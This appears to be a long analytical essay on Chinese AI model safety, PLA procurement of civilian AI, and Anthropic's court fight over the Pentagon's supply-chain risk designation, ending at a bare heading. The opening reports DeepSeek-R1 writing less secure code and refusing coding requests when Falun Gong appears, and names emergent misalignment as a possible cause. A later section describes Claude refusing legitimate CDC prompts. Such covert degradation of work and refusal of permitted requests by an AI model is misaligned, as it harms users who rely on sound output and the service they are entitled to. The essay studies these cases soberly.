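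The refusals are more clearly political. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of coding requests related to Falun Gong, even though its written reasoning contained a valid plan for the code, so it evidently had the skill to do the work. Customers can see a refusal and use another model, but they may not notice a hidden flaw until someone exploits it.

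CrowdStrike cautiously suggested that the code got worse because of "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave a certain way on one subject has unintended effects on others. For example, training DeepSeek to treat Falun Gong as bad might also have made it write worse code for Falun Gong's website. But SecurityBrief New Zealand quotes the researchers as saying that other models may have similar biases with their own trigger words, and that DeepSeek would not write insecure code every time a trigger appeared. To show that Chinese censorship caused the effect, researchers would need to test the same phrases on Western models and retrain a copy of DeepSeek without the political training to see whether the effect disappeared.

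### Separating the explanations

Censorship is only one possible reason Chinese models score lower on safety. Their developers may spend less on safety, they usually publish their models' weights, and the models are somewhat less capable than the best American ones. Testing each explanation requires a separate comparison between models that differ in that respect but are otherwise as similar as possible.

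| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Censorship | One model before and after retraining to answer political questions freely |
| Less safety work | Equally capable open models from two Chinese developers with different safety budgets |
| Open release | One model with and without its developer's outside filters |
| Lag behind the frontier | A Chinese model and an older American one of equal capability, both without filters |

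Comparing open Chinese models with open Western models of the same date would show how much of the gap remains when both are open. Suppose an open Chinese model answered 60% of dangerous questions, an open Western model 50% and a closed Western model 10%. The gap between the Chinese model and the closed Western one would be 50 points, but the gap between the two Western models would already be 40, so politics could account for at most 10 points.

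CAISI's 2025 evaluation came close to comparing Chinese and American open-weight models, because it included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight. If the 5 to 12% range for American models includes gpt-oss, open release explains little of DeepSeek's failure to resist jailbreaks. The comparison has since become harder to make because, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, the United States lacks an open-weight model that can match the Chinese ones on price and performance.

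Safety spending is harder to study because developers don't publish it. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis didn't measure spending or count unpublished tests, and it gave no comparable American figure. Differences among Chinese models are more informative. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, although all three developers work under the same censorship rules. Something else must explain the difference, and the developers' own safety work is a likely candidate.

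Politics can also affect how much developers spend on safety and whether they release their models openly. Beijing's political tests take up developers' time, and the House committee says China's State Council has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But Western companies also publish model weights and save money on safety, so neither practice depends on an authoritarian government.

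To estimate the lag, CAISI gives each model a capability score and each task a difficulty score. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its score, and about a 91% chance if its score is 400 points higher. The lag is roughly the time between an American model reaching a certain score and a Chinese one matching it. CAISI put it at about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while GLM-5.2 matched an American model released six months earlier. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

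Lagging behind can make a model look worse at resisting attacks, because its developer has had less time to learn how to stop them, but it can also make the model less dangerous. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in a joint British and American evaluation. But it never managed to run code of its own choosing in 41 tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while the most capable comparison models did so in an average of 20. Weak safeguards will matter more as Chinese models catch up.

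CAISI could separate much of the lag from the effect of filters by using models it has already tested. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, but it ran Opus 4.6 with filters on in the safeguard tests. CAISI has switched off such filters on other American models to measure their full capability. If it did the same with Opus 4.6 and repeated the questions about hacking and biology, any remaining gap would be much harder to attribute to filters or a late start. Censorship or weaker safety training could still explain that gap, and only the other comparisons could show which.

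## How the Chinese military obtains civilian AI, and whether companies can decline

The PLA can download many Chinese models free of charge, as can the researchers who test them. A company's technology may reach an army because the company has already published it, because the army pays well, or because the state forces the company to help. Only the last of these would show that Chinese companies cannot refuse. The PLA's use of a company's model is therefore not enough to establish the common belief that civil-military fusion obliges companies to help the armed forces, or Thiel's stronger claim that it required researchers to share all work done in China with the PLA.

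### A policy for opening up the arms industry

Fusion grew out of a nearly opposite policy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, hoping to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), reports that Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007 and that Xi Jinping has made it a pillar of his defence policy. Beijing wants the PLA to draw on the technology of the whole economy, and it wants civilian suppliers to compete with state arms makers, which have long been inefficient.

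Xi chairs the Party commission that has directed military-civil fusion since 2017. The commission sets policy, while PLA units and state arms makers make the purchases. Beijing now uses the term less often, and Asia Times reports that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 does not mention it. The plan still calls for "integrated national strategies", so Beijing probably still has the same aim.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone company, shows how the policy is supposed to work. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. It then sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system. They give no indication that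 anyone forced Tengden to make the sale, and its founder came from the arms industry and was continuing to sell to the same customer.

### From a request to a contract

The PLA advertises online for much of what it wants to buy. It may announce that it plans to buy something, ask for price quotations, or invite any qualified company to bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. PLA units wanted software to pick out submarines in sonar recordings, a searchable library of faked videos, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away.

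Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was experimenting, and that it described sensitive projects in surprising detail because it hoped to attract companies that had never worked for it.

After choosing a bidder, the PLA publishes an award notice that names the winner and up to three of the companies that bid, and usually gives the price. The PLA can also buy from a single supplier without a competition. A small public contract may be worth winning even at a low price, because it can lead to work the PLA offers only by invitation.

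Weapons suppliers have traditionally needed several approvals, including a secrecy clearance for classified work, a quality certificate, and a licence to develop or produce certain arms. Even for simpler purchases, many requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years. That rule would have excluded DeepSeek, founded in 2023, throughout the period Probasco and colleagues studied. An older company could still have bid for the same contract and used DeepSeek's model to fulfil it.

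This market counts against Thiel's claim. If fusion already gave the PLA all the research done in China, the PLA would have little reason to advertise thousands of projects and pay companies and universities to do them.

### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They identified the notices using keywords and a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. The notices showed that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract. The study looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more, and sorted them by self-reported ownership. It called a company a "nontraditional vendor" if the company did not report state ownership.

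| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total known value | Average known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors were 72% of these suppliers and won about 48% of the contracts, but received only 26% of the known value. State-owned companies were 12% of the suppliers and received 63% of that value. China Electronics Technology Group, a state conglomerate that makes radars and drones, won 90 contracts. The 72% figure is useful for judging how many companies deal with the PLA, but it is far higher than private companies' share of the work. The number of state-owned companies is calculated from the other two groups, and the total number of their contracts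 is estimated from the published averages.

Nontraditional vendors are not necessarily civilian. Beijing Magicode, for example, sells combat simulations that it says several branches of the PLA use for training and war games. The only nontraditional vendor with 20 or more contracts was iFlytek Digital. It had been a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and iFlytek executives were among its owners after iFlytek sold its shares. Most of the other vendors that McFaul and colleagues describe make drones, simulators or software for analysing images, so their study cannot show how many of China's frontier developers work for the PLA.

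Some of the sellers are better known for civilian research. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts, and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian register of Chinese universities' military ties had rated it low-risk.

The PLA is also buying more AI. It published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20%. But the contracts with known prices add up to only $535.5 million over the two years, while the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four American frontier developers are worth up to $800 million.

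This comparison covers only public contracts, which McFaul and colleagues warn may not be representative. Classified contracts probably include the most sensitive work, for which established arms makers already have clearances. If so, the public contracts make private companies look more important to the PLA than they are.

### How DeepSeek's models reach the PLA

Over about six months in 2025, the PLA specifically requested tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of procurement documents, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker that has clearance for classified projects, builds its machines mainly around Huawei's chips, and seems to earn a significant share of its revenue from defence.

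A supplier like this can download a model's weights, install them on computers with no internet connection, and add military documents or link the model to other software. The supplier does not have to tell DeepSeek, ask its permission or pay it, so DeepSeek never receives a request that it could refuse. Individual engineers can use the models even more easily. A senior designer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

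DeepSeek's 2023 licence for its models prohibited military use "in any way", but in January 2025 the company released its R1 model under the MIT License, a standard open-source licence that allows any use. The earlier ban would have been difficult to enforce on published models and probably would not have stopped the PLA from using them. Meta's licence for its Llama models also prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military intelligence tool on one of them.

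DeepSeek may also have helped the PLA directly. A senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, but the official published no evidence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Xi that February, as did the heads of many other technology companies. The procurement documents do not show whether DeepSeek helped, because the PLA would have issued the same requests either way.

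If DeepSeek stopped publishing its weights, the PLA could keep the models it already has but would miss out on better ones. That could matter because some PLA researchers doubt the current models are reliable enough for combat.

### Red tape, corruption and sanctions

Fusion works less smoothly than its reputation suggests. McFaul and colleagues report that private companies still face high barriers and that state arms makers remain protected from competition, especially for major weapons. Private companies won 61% of the AI contracts for which the notices list them as bidders, and state-owned companies won 63% of theirs. But the notices leave out the weaker bids, and the figures don't count companies that wanted to bid but lacked the approvals.

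Corruption makes it harder still for a newcomer to win on merit. In July 2023 the PLA's equipment department asked the public to report corruption in its purchasing since October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that period, was defence minister by then. He lost that post in October, and the Party expelled him the following June, accusing him of taking and paying bribes. The purge may eventually make purchasing more honest, but in the short run it may also make officials nervous about approving new suppliers.

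Some of the main suppliers, including iFlytek and several research institutes of China Electronics Technology Group, are on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which means they generally cannot buy American technology without a licence. But most of the nontraditional vendors and universities in the CSET study faced no American sanctions. In 2023 and 2024, PLA units were still asking for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, according to Probasco and colleagues.

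Chinese organisations that do military work can also lose foreign partners. In September 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives criticised Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua for their ties to the defence industry. The University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended its partnership with Tsinghua. A university that values such partnerships has a good reason to avoid PLA contracts, if it is free to do so.

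### What Chinese law compels

People who think Chinese companies cannot refuse usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies, including the PLA's own, to ask for such help. Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases.

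The duty is broad, but it concerns intelligence. If a PLA intelligence officer asked a cloud company for a customer's payment records, the company would have almost no legal grounds to refuse and could not tell the customer. It is much less clear that the officer could order the company to spend a year designing drone-swarm software. The article's reference to "the law" provides little protection without independent courts to interpret it.

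The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further, though in peacetime it mostly requires preparations. Once China's leaders order mobilisation, organisations must carry out the tasks they are given. The authorities can assign adult citizens to support the armed forces and requisition civilian equipment and facilities, for which they must pay compensation. In a war over Taiwan, the PLA could presumably take over Alibaba's data centres and put its engineers to work. American law also includes compulsory powers, such as the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic.

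Neither Chinese law clearly obliges an AI company to accept an ordinary PLA contract in peacetime, but officials can pressure a company without citing either law. In November 2020 regulators halted a record share sale by Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. A year later, according to Chinese press reports, the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a serious flaw that one of its engineers had found in Log4j, a widely used program.

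Any executive who received a request from the PLA would remember both disputes, even though neither was about military work. Alibaba has enough private customers to do without the PLA's money, but it has much less protection against a regulator who wants to punish it.

### Companies that want the work

So far the PLA seems to have had little need to force companies to work with it. In the two years that McFaul and colleagues studied, 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders on AI-related contracts, more than twice as many as won one. Defence work can bring higher profit margins than civilian sales, and registered military suppliers may also receive subsidies and gain a better reputation. Of the nontraditional vendors in the study, 73 were founded from 2015 to 2017, when Beijing was encouraging private companies to enter the defence market. Technology companies of every kind were also multiplying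 in those years, so the policy may only partly explain that number.

These bids show that many Chinese companies are willing to work for the PLA. They also show that companies can turn down the kind of work it advertises, since bidding is voluntary and most companies never bid. They can't show what would happen to a company that refused a direct demand, which the government has little reason to make when plenty of companies volunteer.

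Whether companies can decline matters most for technology that only one or two of them have. The PLA could choose among dozens of suppliers for a drone simulator, but if it wanted an unpublished model that only Alibaba had, no other company could supply it, and officials would have a much stronger reason to insist. Such cases have been rare because Chinese developers usually publish their best models. If they begin to keep those models to themselves, the PLA will more often have to ask for them.

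### Companies that have set limits

There is no well-documented case of a Chinese AI company publicly rejecting a PLA request the way Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms. The nearest example is Unitree, a Hangzhou robot maker. In October 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics and four other robotics companies in an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The companies also said they would review customers' plans where possible.

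This promise was narrower than a refusal to serve the military. Some of the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues found were for robotic dogs for observation and surveillance. Unitree could have supplied those without breaking its promise, because a robot that only carries a camera is not a weapon. The letter's signatories also said they did not object to existing technologies that governments used to defend themselves.

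In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers at an exercise in Cambodia with a robotic dog carrying a rifle. Foreign observers thought the robot looked like a Unitree model. If they were right, the PLA or a contractor could have bought it from a shop and attached the rifle later. Unitree's promise would then have failed for much the same reason as Meta's licence, because a company loses control of a product that anyone can buy.

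Unitree's public promise not to arm its products doesn't seem to have angered Beijing. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, attended the same meeting with Xi as Liang in February 2025. A Chinese company can evidently make such a promise and remain in favour. However, Unitree made its promise alongside American companies while trying to sell robots abroad, and it isn't publicly known whether the PLA ever asked for something the promise ruled out.

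DJI, the world's largest drone maker, took a more costly step in April 2022, when it suspended sales in both Russia and Ukraine to keep its drones out of the war. Both armies still got them from other sellers. Refusing the PLA would be much harder for DJI, because the PLA belongs to the government that regulates the company.

### Alibaba and the Pentagon's list

Alibaba denies doing any work for the PLA. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a declassified White House memo that accused the company of giving customers' internet addresses and payment records to the PLA. The memo also claimed that employees had passed on knowledge of unpatched software flaws. Alibaba called the accusations a malicious attempt to damage trade relations, according to Asia Times.

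If the memo is accurate, the help it describes is closer to what the National Intelligence Law requires than to a commercial contract. Alibaba might then have had no choice, and the law's secrecy rule might also prevent it from admitting what it did. Its denial would sound the same whether or not it was true. This puts honest Chinese companies at a disadvantage, because they cannot easily prove that they have never received such a request.

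On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the car maker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies. CBS News' *Pentagon adds Alibaba, others to list of Chinese companies* reports that the list grew from about 130 names to 188, and that Unitree was also added. The listing bars the Pentagon from contracting with the companies and, from 2027, from buying their products through third parties, according to Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*. It is not a formal sanction.

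A company can be on the list without having sold anything to the PLA. The Pentagon said it added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD because they were affiliated with China's industry ministry, which oversees technology policy. It said Unitree had "knowingly received assistance" from the state through a programme for small and medium-sized companies.

| Company | Pentagon's stated reason | Company's response |
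|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Affiliation with the industry ministry | Neither a military company nor part of any fusion strategy |
| Baidu | Affiliation with the industry ministry | "Entirely baseless" |
| BYD | Affiliation with the industry ministry | "Not a military enterprise"; the finding contradicts the facts |

Asia Times cites a more specific claim about BYD. In a 2019 report, the research company Radarlock said that BYD had shared technology and equipment with state arms makers. But the Pentagon's stated reasons would fit many large Chinese technology companies, since few of them can avoid dealing with the industry ministry. Such broad criteria may also defeat one purpose of a blacklist, which is to give companies a reason to decline PLA work, because a company that declines could still be listed for its dealings with a ministry.

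American judges have found fault with some of the Pentagon's listings. DJI has been on the list since October 2022 and has repeatedly objected in public, according to *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist* (Fan, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled that the Pentagon had given no public reason for believing that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. CNA's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* reports that the court told a lower court to reconsider the case and allowed it to look at the classified evidence. The appeals court rejected DJI's other arguments, including its claim that the public record contained no evidence of relevant state assistance. The same month, a judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from listing WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company, because the government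 lacked evidence.

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in June and called its listing "arbitrary and capricious" in a statement to Global Times (*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). A new law barred the Pentagon from doing business with companies whose lobbyists also worked for a listed company, so Washington's lobbying firms had dropped Alibaba. On 26 October, a judge issued a preliminary injunction that suspended this rule for Alibaba but left the company on the list, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. She wanted to examine the Pentagon's evidence before deciding whether the listing was lawful, Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026) reports.

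Alibaba can therefore make the American military defend its claims before a judge. It could not do the same to the PLA in China, because the country's Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing cases about acts of state in national defence. A Chinese company that doesn't want to work for the PLA can choose not to bid for its contracts, but if the PLA insists, the company cannot challenge the demand in court.

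## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the limits of refusal

Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. An American AI developer can sue its own military, and Anthropic did so in two courts on 9 March 2026. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington, although the judges had largely the same facts. The fullest account of those facts is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August.

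### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. National security users had Claude Gov, a version with looser rules than the public one. By January 2026 these rules allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, including when the Pentagon signed the July agreement.

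Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the terms of its agreement with the Pentagon. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the agreement. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company also could not alter it or switch it off.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of 9 January presumably left Michael less room to compromise.

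Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the meeting and described these threats to the court. The government did not dispute her account, so the threat to use the Act is well established. Hegseth never carried it out.

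### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept an order he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill it before other customers' orders. Even in peacetime, a steelmaker might have to supply a shipyard before a car factory. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. But the president cannot use this power over employment contracts, so he could not order an Anthropic engineer to stay in the job.

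The government could probably have used the Act to make Anthropic keep supplying Claude Gov, or to give the Pentagon priority access to the company's computing power. An order for Claude without the two restrictions would have been easier to challenge. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may turn down a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude and that the restrictions were part of its regular terms of sale.

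The government could have answered that Claude was the same product with or without a contract clause. That answer is fairly strong because Anthropic had no technical controls to remove. It would have been much weaker if the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to retrain the model to refuse fewer requests, since retraining would be new work. No court had to decide the question, because Hegseth chose the designation instead.

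### The orders of February and March

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to stop, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help in the meantime.

Hegseth's post on X followed a little over an hour later. Besides ordering the designation, he barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a maker of army boots from using Claude to answer customer emails.

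The formal designations followed on 3 March. Hegseth made one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed to protect the Pentagon's most sensitive computer systems, and the other under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, § 3252 covers Pentagon contracts, while the 2018 Act could cover all federal contracts. Lawfare identified only one earlier public use of either law, in September 2025.

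*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that Anthropic needed two lawsuits because a company must challenge a § 4713 exclusion in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the § 3252 designation. On 8 April, with the United States at war with Iran, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a conflict.

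### Retaliation or a contract dispute

Both courts accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had then acted against the company, but they disagreed about whether the speech was the reason.

Lin asked whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive, and then whether the government could prove it would have acted the same way without that criticism. The government's only written rationale from the time was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, after the designation had been signed, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin thought an official who really feared sabotage would have been unlikely to keep negotiating, and she ruled that the government had unlawfully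 retaliated.

The D.C. Circuit treated the case as a contract dispute. In its order of 8 April, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. On 25 September two of the three judges ruled that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a term the Pentagon considered essential, and was entitled to do so. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises their reasoning.

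The timing fits both accounts, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was a refusal and also a public criticism. Lin argued that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have prevented Anthropic's designation, since government lawyers later said they would fear secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. This argument is unconvincing because Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic could avoid the designation by agreeing before the deadline.

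The breadth of the February orders is better evidence of retaliation. The Pentagon could have replaced Claude without stopping the boot maker from using it, and government lawyers conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. But this evidence is stronger against the orders, which were part of Lin's case, than against the narrower § 4713 designation before the D.C. Circuit.

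### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

The courts also applied laws with different wording.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
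| Notice to the company | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Congress defined a supply-chain risk in § 3252 as the danger that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin took this to mean covert and hostile acts, which would not include a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. Michael had argued that the restrictions gave Anthropic an "operational veto", but Lin found no sign that the company would tamper with its model.

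She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps meant to prevent mistakes. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. The Pentagon's rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it while he was negotiating the contract. His reasons also changed. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the danger of altered updates.

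The wording of § 4713 is broader, covering "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. According to Steptoe, the majority thought that this included a supplier with no hostile intent, and that judges should resolve ambiguities in the government's favour when national security is at stake. The majority did not dispute Lin's reading of § 3252 or her finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. Both rulings can therefore stand as interpretations of two different laws.

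Judge Karen Henderson dissented. *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (Whitford, 2026) reports that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She thought § 4713 required the same malicious intent as § 3252, and that the Pentagon had therefore misused it too.

The phrase "any person" widens the group of people who can pose a risk, but they might still need to mean harm, so it supports the majority less than it may seem to. A disloyal engineer at a friendly company, for example, could sabotage a product without being an adversary in the usual sense. Since "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, Henderson's reading is at least as natural. But a person can extract data without malice, and Congress applied "maliciously" to only one item on the list.

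The courts also disagreed about notice. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said that it received the Pentagon's determination on 19 March, 16 days after Hegseth made it. Lin held that the company should have had a chance to reply before the designation took effect, because the matter was not urgent enough to prevent this. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the matter was urgent. But Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. His best defence is that removing Claude overnight might have endangered operations that already relied on it.

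### Claude's refusals

To uphold the blacklisting, the D.C. Circuit had to find only that Hegseth's concern was reasonable, not that Claude was dangerous. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes a warning from Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. According to Steptoe, the majority pointed to two incidents. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

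Lin described what seem to be the same events in less alarming terms. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem, and Lin saw no evidence that the CDC was dissatisfied with the result.

Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in the operation while talking to a software vendor. He did not say that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael also recalled a meeting on 4 December at which Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon could call them to request an exception to a restriction. A commander who might need an answer within seconds would have good reason to dislike this arrangement.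 But it concerned permission under the contract, and Anthropic had no means of turning Claude off if the company denied a request.

The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after installation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

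The CDC's experience shows that Claude sometimes refuses legitimate requests, which is a reasonable worry for an army. It is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which lacks the commercial version's real-time blocking of requests, although its training could still lead it to refuse. The Pentagon also tests every new version and decides when to install it, so it could keep the old model if a new one refused too often.

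The majority's reasoning would apply to any AI supplier, because every developer trains its models and releases new ones. In Lin's court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that the difference was its lack of trust in Anthropic. If a developer's ability to influence its own model is enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate OpenAI or Google on much the same grounds whenever it stopped trusting them.

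### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

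Many outsiders had taken Anthropic's side before the September ruling. The Clearinghouse's record of the case lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, former civilian heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The employees supported Anthropic even though their companies could gain business from its exclusion.

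The same record lists one brief for the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier. But to justify the designation, he would need to show that ordinary purchasing rules could not keep Claude out of other contractors' products. Lin found that the Pentagon had never explained why they couldn't.

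In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the full court to reject the petition, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept, because the government has rarely used the law and the majority's interpretation could cover every AI company that sells to the Pentagon.

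The full court had not ruled by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a confident prediction. The San Francisco ruling may not be final either, because the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

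### What refusal cost Anthropic

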